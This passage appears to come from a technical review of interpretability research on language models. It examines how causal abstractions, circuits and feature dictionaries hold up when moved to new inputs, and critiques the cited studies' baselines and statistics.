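Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but has lost the information needed to change one language into another. However, a subspace with no influence would give much the same result. When both cities are English-speaking, the algorithm predicts that the answer will still be "English" after the swap, so the swap succeeds even if it changes nothing. A subspace with no influence would therefore pass every swap between cities that share a language and fail every other swap, and the largest groups would correspond to the most common languages. For example, if 25% of the cities were English-speaking, 20% were Spanish-speaking and the rest had many different languages, slightly more than 10% of pairs would be linked.

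An inert subspace would also leave the other attributes unchanged, as required. The classifier's success is not evidence against an inert subspace, because the model's activations can represent a city's language even if the chosen subspace has no effect. The difference between 14.3% and 10% is a small sign that the subspace does something, since an inert one would succeed equally often in both directions. However, the two figures may come from different sets of pairs. Swapping a random subspace of the same size would be a useful control. Geiger and colleagues required in 2021 that at least one swap change the algorithm's answer, a condition that a group made up entirely of English-speaking cities would fail.

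### Different algorithms for different inputs

Li and colleagues leave the poorly explained inputs in a separate group. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) instead try to assign such inputs to other algorithms. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, each between 1 and 10. In the first four layers, DAS could find a separate subspace for each number, but by layer 11 it could find only the total. In the layers between, an algorithm that first computes $X+Y$ fitted better than those that start with another pair, but none fitted perfectly. The researchers suggest that at a given layer, the network has reached different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

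Their combined model divides the inputs into groups and uses a different algorithm for each. One of the available algorithms is trivial: its only internal variable is the final answer, so it is always accurate but does not explain how the network reached that answer. The strength of a combined model is the share of inputs assigned to the other, non-trivial algorithms:

$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial algorithm}}{\text{all inputs}}.$$

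The researcher sets a minimum IIA, and a greedy search assigns as many inputs as it can to non-trivial algorithms without letting any group fall below that minimum. Raising the minimum therefore tends to reduce strength.

In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluates short logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. When the required IIA was 80%, each algorithm alone covered all the inputs, so combining algorithms could not increase coverage. When the required IIA was 100%, no single algorithm in the reported comparisons covered more than half of the inputs, while some combinations covered 75% and one covered 88%.

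The gain is smaller when we count swaps instead of inputs, because the search scores only swaps within each group. Suppose a combination covers 75% of inputs, with 50% in one group and 25% in another. The swaps within these groups make up 31% of all ordered pairs, compared with 25% for the larger group alone. The IIA of 100% doesn't cover swaps between inputs assigned to different algorithms.

Adding algorithms would increase coverage even if the failures had no pattern. If 80% of swaps between the 64 inputs succeeded, at random and independently in each direction, the largest group without any failures would probably have 11 or 12 members. A second algorithm with its own random failures could cover about as many of the remaining inputs, nearly doubling the total. The groups that Pîslar and colleagues found are much larger than this, so they reflect some structure in the network. But an increase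 in coverage from combining two algorithms does not by itself show that the network uses both.

Pîslar and colleagues chose the groups and measured their IIA on the same inputs. For the logical expressions, they also trained each alignment map on 4,096 examples, the number of ordered pairs that 64 inputs can form. Since those 64 inputs are the whole task, the result can still describe it accurately. On a task with too many possible inputs to list, a combined model would need a rule that assigns each new input to an algorithm.

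### Choosing a domain after seeing the failures

Every abstraction holds on some small set of inputs, because a single input that the network answers correctly will always pass when paired only with itself. Researchers can make any hypothesis appear true by checking which inputs fail and then restricting the claim to the rest. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers of scientific papers, describes the general error as circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to choose subgroups and to test a claim about them. Its main remedy is to use separate data for the two steps.

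Li and colleagues follow this advice when they test their classifiers on unseen inputs. The 90% IIA for prompts chosen by position is therefore better evidence than the 98% within the English and Spanish groups, because the search selected those groups for their high success rate. The position rule also has the advantage that anyone can apply it to a new prompt before running a swap.

Even with separate data, some conclusions about the groups are not justified. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) shows that when an algorithm finds groups by clustering, standard tests for a difference between the groups' averages give far too many false positives, even if researchers define the groups on one dataset and test them on another. For example, if we divide a population at its median height and then divide a new sample at the same height, the two groups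 in the new sample will also differ in average height, although the population does not consist of two distinct types of people.

Similarly, a classifier can separate new prompts into a well-explained group and a poorly explained one even if there are not two distinct kinds of prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the positional signal widens towards the middle of the list, so a threshold other than 98% might have put the boundary somewhere other than between statements 2 and 3. The domain would still help predict which swaps succeed, but it would not show that the model switches mechanisms at that boundary.

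### When the boundary moves

Li and colleagues tested their classifiers on new inputs from the same distribution as the original sample. On inputs from a different distribution, both the abstraction and the classifier that marks where it holds can fail.

A classifier can become much less useful when a smaller share of inputs falls inside the domain, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose that it correctly identifies 90% of the inputs inside the domain and 90% of those outside. If 40% of all inputs are inside, then 86% of the inputs it admits are inside, and so are both inputs in 73% of admitted pairs. If only 10% of all inputs are inside, these figures fall to 50% and 25%.

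The boundary can also move with the length of the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the number of statements from 3 to 20 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and found that the positional mechanism became less effective at middle positions as the lists grew longer. A classifier that had learned to admit positions 0, 1, 2 and 9 from lists of ten would also admit position 9 in a list of 20, where it is in the middle. A rule such as "near either end" would probably transfer better, but both rules fit the original prompts equally well, so the researcher would have to choose between them on other grounds.

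Extra text between the statements also moved the boundary. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of filler, Gemma retained almost no positional information about the first half of the list, apart from the first statement. Positions 1 and 2 would therefore no longer belong to the domain, although the order of the statements had not changed. Choosing randomly among 12 phrasings of each statement, by contrast, did not change the overall pattern. If every prompt in a sample has ten statements, one phrasing and no filler, there is no evidence about which of these changes matter.

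To learn where an abstraction stops working, a classifier also needs examples of it failing. In the five-variable puzzle, the method would put (0,0) and (1,1) in one group, so the classifier would have no failures to learn from and no basis for rejecting (1,0), where the chain fails. A researcher could add a separate check that rejects any input unlike those in the sample. That would exclude (1,0), but a strict version would also exclude prompts with harmless changes, such as an extra comma.

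## Measured losses when an explanation is moved to new inputs

To find out which changes of input matter, researchers can fit an explanation on one set of inputs, hold it fixed, and score it on another. They can then compare the new score with the explanation's original score, to see how much it dropped, and with the score of an explanation fitted on the new inputs, to see how much better someone could have done there. Sometimes an explanation scores higher on the new inputs than on its original ones but still scores well below one fitted on the new inputs. The studies below use different measures, so a drop of 0.1 in one is not comparable to a drop of 0.1 in another.

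### Alignment maps under new prices and wording

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this kind on Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt contains an amount and two prices, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and the model must say yes only if the amount falls between them. One candidate algorithm has an internal variable for whether the amount is above the lower bound. Another has a variable for each bound. Wu and colleagues fitted alignment maps with a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates a variable needs. The two algorithms reached an IIA of 0.90 and 0.86, slightly above the model's accuracy of 0.85. Two rival algorithms, which use the midpoint of the price range or treat the range as a single unit, reached about 0.7, but they scored about 0.6 even with a random rotation.

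The researchers then kept the rotation fixed and changed the prompts. To test new prices, they first fitted a map on prompts that all used the same price range.

| Variables | Test prompts | Alpaca's accuracy | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bounds | Varied price ranges, as in fitting | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Both bounds | Irrelevant text added at the start | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Both bounds | "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" | 0.84 | 0.83 |
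| Lower bound | Range 5.49 to 8.49, as in fitting | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Lower bound | Range 2.51 to 5.51 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The change of prices is a demanding test because about 30% of the amounts that a prompt could contain, such as 4.00 dollars, are below the old lower bound but above the new one. If the subspace had recorded only whether the amount was more than 5.49 dollars, it would have supplied the wrong value for all of these. The IIA of 0.95 therefore suggests that the subspace holds the result of a comparison with whatever bound the prompt gives.

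Each IIA in the table is the highest across all the layers and word positions tested, so the best location could differ from row to row. But the pattern of IIA across locations was fairly stable. It correlated at 0.99 with the original pattern after the researchers added irrelevant text, and at 0.87 after they changed the answer words. The second correlation rose to 0.92 when they left out the top three layers at the last word, where the model has apparently begun to combine the result of the comparison with the corresponding answer word.

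As a control, Wu and colleagues ran the same search on the first layer of an untrained network with the same design. IIA reached 69% at best, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer, and fell to 0% in every transfer test. The search had found ways to push the untrained network towards "yes" or "no", and also towards "dog" and "give". Moving the map made the difference between trained and untrained networks much clearer, as it did with the IOI maps that transferred to unseen names only in a trained network.

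The map for both bounds lost accuracy on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answers incorrectly, where IIA fell from 0.86 to 0.71. Wu and colleagues point out that this is far above the model's accuracy on those prompts, which is zero by construction, and suggest that the model uses the same variables but narrowly misses the right answer. But zero is too low a baseline, because even a subspace with no influence could score above it. There are only two possible answers, so swapping such a subspace would leave the wrong answer unchanged, and that answer matches the algorithm's whenever the swap reverses the correct one. If half the swaps did so, the subspace would score 50%. IIA across locations still correlated at 0.84 with the original pattern, which is better evidence for a shared mechanism.

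In the tests with new prices, contexts and answer words, Alpaca's accuracy stayed within about a point of its earlier level. Wu and colleagues had also limited the price ranges to widths between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars, because the model made errors outside those limits. The small losses are therefore evidence only about changes that the model handles well.

### One direction for several kinds of sentence

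A newer test of DAS moves a single direction between grammatical constructions. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, studied sentences in which an early phrase is the object of a later verb. "I know who the man liked" is complete because "who" is the object of "liked", but "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". They tested seven such constructions, including questions, relative clauses and clefts such as "It was the boy that the man liked".

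In one experiment on Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, researchers fitted a direction on six constructions and used it unchanged on the seventh. They measured how much a swap raised the odds of the continuation that suited the source sentence. This measure differs from IIA, since a swap can change the odds greatly without changing the model's answer.

The direction had a significantly larger effect on the held-out construction than on two control tasks, at every word position in single-clause sentences. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other contrasted verbs that need an object with verbs that don't, so the likely continuations were again a full stop and "him". A direction that only made a full stop more likely would have worked on that control too, so the transfer between constructions is better evidence of a shared representation.

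Transfer was weaker when the missing object changed from a person ("who") to a thing ("what"). This was true even within a single construction, though linguists do not usually think this change affects sentence structure. A researcher who fitted the direction only on sentences about people would have seen no sign of the problem.

When Boguraev and colleagues fitted directions on one construction at a time, transfer was often asymmetric. Directions fitted on common constructions tended to work on rare ones, and rare constructions tended to benefit from directions fitted on others. The researchers suggest that models develop robust mechanisms for common constructions and reuse them for rare ones. But directions fitted on relative clauses, the most common construction, transferred poorly, and fronted objects, as in "Actually, the boy the man liked", benefited little from other constructions'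 directions despite being rare. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to grammatical differences from the other constructions. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and seven constructions are too few to test it.

They also applied directions found on one-clause sentences to two-clause sentences. The effect was strong at the first three positions, dropped at the first verb, and partly recovered towards the last verb. The strong effect at the start is not really evidence of transfer, because these models read from left to right and both kinds of sentence begin the same way. The activations at the first three positions therefore cannot reflect whether a second clause will follow. The inputs differ only from the first verb onwards, where the effect dropped.

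### Simplified models on brackets and code

Another way to check an explanation is to build it into the network and see whether the network still behaves the same. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) does this with small transformers trained to predict the right closing bracket in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten levels deep. The first layer appears to compute how deeply nested each position is. The second layer then uses this depth to attend to the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

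An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier one to determine how much to attend to each. Friedman and colleagues reduced the second layer's keys and queries to the few directions along which they varied most in 1,000 training sequences. They then measured how often the simplified network and the original made the same prediction, and how similar their attention patterns were. These comparisons involve no swaps and no high-level model, so they do not measure IIA.

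With only four dimensions, the simplified network matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on new sequences with familiar structures, meaning patterns of opening and closing brackets that had occurred in training. On unfamiliar structures, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from the original's. Replacing each key and query with the nearest of a few typical ones had a similar result. Because sequences with familiar structures were also shorter, the researchers tested short and long sequences with unfamiliar structures separately, and reported consistent gaps.

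The few dimensions that remain capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. These features can be enough to match brackets in some sequences but not others. After "( [ { }", the next closing bracket should be "]", to match the "[" at depth 2, which is also the most recent opening bracket at an even depth. After "( [ { ( ) }", "]" is again correct, but the most recent opening bracket at an even depth is the inner "(", at depth 4. A rule based on odd and even depths therefore works until the sequence goes two levels deeper and comes back. When the networks made mistakes, they often attended to brackets two levels too high or too low, as this rule would.

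On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, the original networks were right about 75% of the time. A simplified version with eight dimensions failed in many cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly. In a different simplification, Friedman and colleagues replaced the second layer's attention, which goes almost entirely to one bracket, with one-hot attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring bracket. This version closely matched the original on familiar and unfamiliar structures, but it was slightly more accurate at unseen depths. At those depths, the original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but still made the wrong prediction because it gave too much to others.

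A researcher relying on the four-dimensional version would therefore predict failures that don't occur, and one relying on one-hot attention would miss real failures. One-hot attention passed the test on unfamiliar structures but failed the test on depth, so success under one shift did not guarantee success under another. It failed on depth even though it requires no fitting data.

In a second set of experiments, Friedman and colleagues trained networks to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested up to three levels deep, then simplified one attention head at a time. On characters that the original network predicted correctly, the simplified networks agreed with it less often in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. More deeply nested Java functions produced no visible gap in agreement. The researchers suggest that the type of bracket in human-written code is related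 to other parts of the context, so the network does not depend on a single precise comparison.

The largest gaps were for names that had appeared earlier in the same function. Reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on these names to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in other languages. This head seems to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. The network apparently needs more of the head's dimensions to do this in an unfamiliar language, where it has fewer other clues. Averaging over all characters would mostly hide this loss, because spaces and common keywords are much less affected.

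### Circuits moved between versions of a task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran the largest of these transfer tests. They made 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt lists where several items are, as in "The fan is in box E, the computer is in box H", and the model must then say what one of the boxes contains. The variants of a task differed in wording, complexity, or the type of word used, such as names or letters.

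For each variant, the researchers estimated how much each connection in the model contributed to the answer, averaged the estimates over 600 prompts, and kept the top 5% of connections as the circuit. They measured the circuit's faithfulness on 200 test prompts from its own variant and from others. They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on the tasks it could do.

Rai and colleagues compared each circuit with a fresh one. If $f(C_i, D_j)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit from variant $i$ on prompts from variant $j$, the shortfall is

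$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j).$$

A circuit fails to transfer if the shortfall exceeds an allowance for sampling error in the test prompts, typically about 0.06. The researchers applied this test in both directions to 136 pairs of variants.

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
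| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One-way transfer is thus the most common result, but the size of the loss varies widely. Shortfalls in the addition task were at most about 0.03 and counted as failures only because the sampling error was so small. The largest losses were many times greater. The examples below compare a circuit's score on a new variant with its score on its own variant and with the score of a fresh circuit on the new one.

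| Model | Circuit from | Score there | Moved to | Score there | Fresh circuit's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Question about item 1 of 8 | 0.80 | Item 8 of 8 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| Qwen | Question about item 8 of 8 | 0.93 | Item 1 of 8 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| Llama | IOI with two names | 0.90 | Three names | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Llama | IOI with three names | 0.98 | Two names | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Llama | List of two items | 0.65 | Five items | 0.76 | 1.03 |
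| Llama | IOI with names | 0.90 | Letters | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Llama | IOI with letters | 0.92 | Names | 0.79 | 0.90 |

In the top row, the circuit for the first item falls from 0.80 to 0.27 on questions about the eighth item, where the eighth item's own circuit scores 0.93. (The paper's main text gives the fall as 0.93 to 0.27, but its full results show that 0.93 is the score of the eighth item's own circuit.) The first item's circuit scores between 0.68 and 0.89 on questions about items 2 to 7, so most of the loss comes at the last item. In the earlier swap experiments on lists of statements, a positional account worked for both the first statements and the last. So one high-level account might cover inputs for which the model relies on different connections.

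The comparisons can disagree, as they do for the circuit from two-item lists. This circuit was mediocre to begin with, scoring 0.65, and its score rose to 0.76 on five-item lists. It still counts as a failure because a fresh circuit scored much higher on those lists.

In these examples, circuits found on the more complex version of a task usually worked on the simpler one, but not the reverse. With three names or eight items, the model has more candidates to rule out, and a circuit that can do this may include most of what the simpler prompts require. Rai and colleagues mention this possibility and a weaker one, that the two versions use different mechanisms that share some parts. Either would be a reason to look for circuits on the hardest prompts the model can answer.

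However, their criterion counts only shortfalls, and a circuit can also overshoot. In Qwen, the circuit from lists of eight items scored 1.98 on lists of two items, meaning it produced almost twice the full model's preference for the right answer. That counts as a successful transfer, although the circuit doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour. Some of the one-way transfers might become failures in both directions if the criterion also penalised overshooting.

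The criterion can also count a good result as a failure. In Qwen, one of the seven pairs that failed in both directions was questions about the third item and questions about the eighth. On questions about the third item, the eighth item's circuit scored 0.96 and the fresh circuit scored 1.08. The shortfall is 0.12, but 0.96 is closer than 1.08 to 1, the score of a circuit that matches the full model.

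The best evidence of a difference in mechanism comes from IOI prompts that replace the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". In all three models, circuits found on prompts with names failed on prompts with letters, and vice versa. Llama answered every test prompt of both kinds correctly, so difficulty does not explain the failure in that model. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues also removed connections directly instead of estimating their effects, and again each circuit fell almost 0.3 short on the other's prompts. However, the two kinds of prompt also differ in the word just before the answer, because those with letters end in "gave a drink to Person".

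Circuits also vary with the prompts used to find them. When the researchers found circuits on two separate halves of the same variant's prompts, the two circuits shared 58% of their combined connections. For two different variants, the typical figure was 54% if circuits transferred in both directions, 55% if in only one, and 45% if in neither, so overlap barely distinguishes one-way from two-way transfer. The allowance for sampling error covers only the test prompts, so part of a shortfall could be due to the particular prompts used to find the circuit.

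### Circuits found on a mixture of tasks

An obvious remedy for narrow circuits is to find them on a wider range of prompts. This can work well for faithfulness, but it makes a high score harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues mixed pairs of tasks in equal parts and looked for one circuit per mixture, keeping the number of prompts and connections the same. For addition and entity binding in Llama, the results were:

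| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks are almost useless on each other's prompts, but the circuit from the mixture works on both. It mostly combines the other two. Of its connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A researcher who saw only the mixture's scores might conclude that the model uses a single mechanism for both tasks.

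A task can be well covered even when it makes up a minority of the data mixture. In GPT-2 small, a circuit for repeated sequences scored −0.47 on IOI. When IOI prompts made up 30% of the mixture, the resulting circuit was 88% as faithful as a dedicated IOI circuit, and at 40% it was equally faithful.

Mixing does not always have this effect. With a cruder way of estimating each connection's contribution, the circuit from the mixture of addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Even with the better method, adding more kinds of prompt can weaken a circuit on some of them. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on a mixture of two IOI word orders scored 0.40 on prompts that mention the indirect object first, while a circuit found on that word order alone scored 0.59.

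Faithfulness does not distinguish one mechanism from two because it tests each prompt separately, against its own counterfactual, so pooling two sets of prompts adds no test that connects them. IIA on the pooled set includes tests that combine prompts from both sets, as in the logic task, and these should often fail if a variable has different locations in the two sets.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one before looking for circuits. Their method completely separated different tasks. Within a task, it was most useful for the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in both directions. The circuits from its groups clearly covered different variants in four of these pairs, whereas random groups showed a boundary between variants in two. For the other pairs, its groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

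### Which changes cost most

The smallest losses mostly came from changes to details that the algorithm treats as interchangeable: new prices, new answer words, irrelevant text, or a different phrasing of the same sum. Larger losses came from changes to what the network must track, such as a third name, a new pattern of brackets, a second clause, or a different position in a list.

The loss doesn't always grow with the size of the change to the prompt. Replacing a person with a thing weakened the transfer of directions between sentences with the same structure. Deeper nesting caused a loss in sequences made up only of brackets, but no visible loss in Java. In sequence completion, circuits also transferred between repeated patterns that required the model to match two, three or four earlier words. A researcher therefore can't reliably tell from the prompts alone which changes will weaken an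 explanation.

These studies cannot show which type of explanation transfers best. The alignment maps in Alpaca lost the least, but Wu and colleagues moved them between prompts on which the model was about equally accurate, while Rai and colleagues included some much harder variants. GPT-2 small is right on about 99% of IOI prompts with two names but only 61% of those with three. Rai and colleagues warn that a drop in faithfulness may reflect harder prompts rather than a change in mechanism. A fair comparison would move an alignment map, a simplified model and a circuit between the same two sets of prompts in the same network.

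### A changed mechanism or a narrow fit

A loss on new inputs can mean that the network processes them differently, in which case the explanation may still be right about the original inputs. It can also mean that the network processes them the same way, but the explanation left out parts that only the new inputs require.

The bracket experiments are a clear example of a simplification that fits only a narrow range of inputs. The original network succeeded on unfamiliar structures using the same attention head, so the information it needed must have been in the dimensions that the simplification removed. Friedman and colleagues consider two possible reasons for the loss. The 1,000 sequences used for fitting may not have included all the relevant variation, in which case more varied sequences would help. Or the missing features may vary so little compared with others that a method that keeps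 the largest sources of variation would drop them even if the data included them.

Refitting part of the explanation on the new inputs can show how much of a loss is avoidable. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, did this for feature dictionaries such as sparse autoencoders, in which each feature has a learned direction. They kept the rule that determines which features are active and how strongly, but adjusted the features' directions using about 2,000 activations from the new text. They needed no labels and did not change the network.

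The dictionaries were tested on newer web text, financial filings and prompts designed to make models state falsehoods. One measure was how much the model's output changed when the dictionary's 32 most important features were removed. A larger change means the dictionary had identified features that matter more. After the adjustment, the score for one type of dictionary in GPT-2 small rose from 0.74 to 0.96 on the prompts designed to produce falsehoods. For Pythia-1.4B on financial filings, it rose from 0.83 to 1.65. Each network stayed the same throughout, so the improvement must come from the dictionary.

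The main comparisons give scores only for the new text, so they do not show how much the dictionaries had lost when moved to it. The adjustment might have improved them on the original text as well. It also changes what the features do, so the adjusted dictionary is partly a new explanation. Lim and colleagues note that a feature can be active on the same inputs as before and still have a different meaning or effect once its direction changes.

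Lim and colleagues trace the loss to geometry. The new text changes which directions carry most of the activations' size, while the dictionary still covers the old ones. Let $\delta$ be the distance between the subspace that the dictionary covers and the best subspace of the same dimension, $r$, for the new text. Let $L$ be the average squared length of the part of an activation that a subspace misses. They prove that

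$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\delta^2 \;\le\; L_{\text{dictionary}} - L_{\text{best}} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min}}{2}\,\delta^2.$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the average squared sizes of the new activations along their strongest and weakest directions, and $\gamma$ is the drop in that size from direction $r$ to the next one. A dictionary that covers the wrong subspace therefore misses more of the activations than necessary, and the extra loss is at most proportional to the square of the distance.

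This result concerns how much of the activations the dictionary covers, not whether its features have the right effects. In GPT-2 small, when the researchers rotated the dictionary to make $\delta$ exactly zero, the score for removing features fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The score was 0.85 when they refitted the directions without the rotation, and 0.96 when they did both. A dictionary can therefore cover the right subspace and still score poorly if its features point in the wrong directions within it.

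For circuits, the test already includes fitting a new circuit to the new prompts, but this doesn't show which explanation of the loss is right. If the new circuit has high faithfulness, some small set of connections can handle the new prompts. The old circuit may have missed those connections because the model uses another mechanism on the new prompts, or because one larger mechanism has parts that were idle on the old ones. Similarly, someone who had only watched a program process short lists could describe its special case for long lists as a second algorithm or as the rest of the first one.

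Swaps between the old and new inputs would provide more direct evidence on whether they share a variable. In the test with new prices, paired prompts always had the same price range. A researcher could instead use a source prompt with the range 5.49 to 8.49 dollars and a base prompt with the range 2.51 to 5.51. If the source amount is 6.00 and the base amount is 2.00, the swap should give "yes", because the source amount is above its own lower bound and the base amount is below its own upper bound. If such swaps succeeded as often as swaps within each range, the later layers would be reading the variable in the same way for both ranges. If they failed while swaps within each range succeeded, the network would have the same variable for both ranges but store or read it differently.

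## Predicting a model's errors on shifted inputs from its causal variables

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, use swaps from new inputs into old ones to predict which answers a language model gets wrong on shifted inputs. They assume that a model that is consistently right on a task uses a systematic solution. If a new input doesn't produce the expected value in one of that solution's variables, the model's answer is more likely to be wrong. Their results are the main positive evidence that an abstraction found on one set of inputs is useful on another.

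### Testing one input against verified runs

The stronger of their two methods, counterfactual simulation, needs a high-level model, an alignment map (which they fit with DAS) and a set of verified inputs, meaning inputs from the fitting distribution that the network answered correctly. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on the new input. Record its answer and the activations that carry the variable.
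2. Insert those activations into the run on a verified input.
3. Work out what the high-level model outputs for the verified input once the variable has the new input's value.
4. Check whether the network's output matches.
5. Repeat with other verified inputs. The share of matches is the new input's score.

In IOI, for example, the variable records whether the answer is the first or second name in the prompt. If the answer to the new prompt is its second name, a verified prompt that mentions William and then Elizabeth should now produce "Elizabeth", whichever name it repeats.

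In the notation used earlier for IIA, the score of a new input $s$ over $k$ verified inputs is

$$\mathrm{score}(s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{b} \mathbb{1}\Big[\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{H}, b, s, V) = \kappa\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{N}, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)\Big].$$

Unlike IIA, which averages over both sources and bases, this score keeps the source fixed, so a user can use it to decide which individual answers to check. The classifiers that place inputs inside or outside an abstraction's domain also assess inputs one at a time, but training them requires examples of failed swaps. Counterfactual simulation requires only correct answers, but it can't score an input until someone has run the network on it.

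Step 3 requires a value for the variable on the new input. Huang and colleagues allow that value to come from either the input or the model's answer. The five-variable puzzle shows how much this choice can matter. The verified inputs are (0,0) and (1,1), and the new input is (1,0). In the first row below, the task is to copy $X_2$, but the network copies $X_1$ by way of $X_3$. In the second row, the task is to copy $X_1$, and the network is the twin whose extra neuron changes the output when $X_1$ exceeds $X_2$.

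| Source of the error | Right answer | Network's answer | Output after inserting $X_3$ | Score, value from input | Score, value from answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_3$ already has the wrong value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| The extra neuron changes the output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |

An error predictor misses errors already in the variable if it takes the value from the model's answer, and misses later errors if it takes the value from the input. In IOI, anyone who can work out the value from the input also knows the right answer and could compare it with the model's. An error predictor is more useful when nobody has the right answer, for instance when a model names the country of an obscure city. The value must then come from the model's answer, so the predictor will miss a wrong country if the model retrieves it with no sign of an error.

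### Value probing, baselines and AUC

The second method, value probing, reads the variable without changing any run. A linear classifier learns from verified inputs to predict the variable's value, such as "first" or "second". A new input's score is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value, so an activation near the boundary between two values scores low. Huang and colleagues suggest that activations outside the familiar range may also get low scores. But a linear classifier with two classes can give them high scores, because its highest probability rises as an activation moves away from the boundary.

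The baselines for these methods are confidence scores and correctness probes. Confidence scores use the probability the model gives to its own output, either over the first few tokens or over the tokens that contain the answer. Correctness probes are linear classifiers trained on activations from right and wrong answers. Some use activations at the last token of the prompt, and others use activations that carry information irrelevant to the high-level model.

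The measure of success is AUC-ROC (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

### Results on ten shifts

The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks with two shifts each. The tasks were IOI, the price comparison from the Alpaca study, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. In the last task, the model sees a passage and must not reveal which book it comes from.

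| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Best confidence score | Best baseline probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: different currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Prices: typos | 96% → 80% | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.875 |
| IOI: names in Chinese | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| IOI: reworded prompt | 98% → 71% | 0.650 | 0.749 | 0.815 |
| Cities: prompt in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.812 | 0.939 |
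| Cities: different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice: new option labels | 65% → 60% | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.765 |
| Multiple choice: misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded request | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.660 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts. The most impressive result came when Huang and colleagues fitted the alignment map on common American names and tested it on the names of ancient Chinese poets, written in Chinese characters. The model got 17% of these prompts wrong, and the swaps separated its right and wrong answers almost perfectly.

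Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. Their table shows that this is a difference in AUC points, since counterfactual simulation averages 0.862 and the best single baseline, confidence over the first few tokens, averages 0.723. Compared with whichever baseline did best on each shift, counterfactual simulation has an average gain of about 6 points and a median gain of about 4. This comparison is harsh, since nobody would know in advance which baseline to choose. The gains in this comparison are also uneven, with two shifts, the currency sign and the Chinese names, accounting for about 70% of the total.

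The figures in the table also depend on knowing how to find the answer in the model's text. A simpler version of counterfactual simulation, which uses only the probabilities of the first few tokens, averages 0.810, but it scores 0.624 with the different currency sign, slightly below the best confidence score.

On the original inputs, counterfactual simulation averaged 0.90, only slightly better than the 0.88 of ordinary probes on the last token. On the shifted inputs, counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.86, while the probes fell to 0.71. A correctness probe that read the causal variables, without any swaps, averaged 0.78 on the shifted inputs, so part of the benefit comes from choosing the right activations. Value probing averaged only 0.75 and scored 0.611 on the Chinese names.

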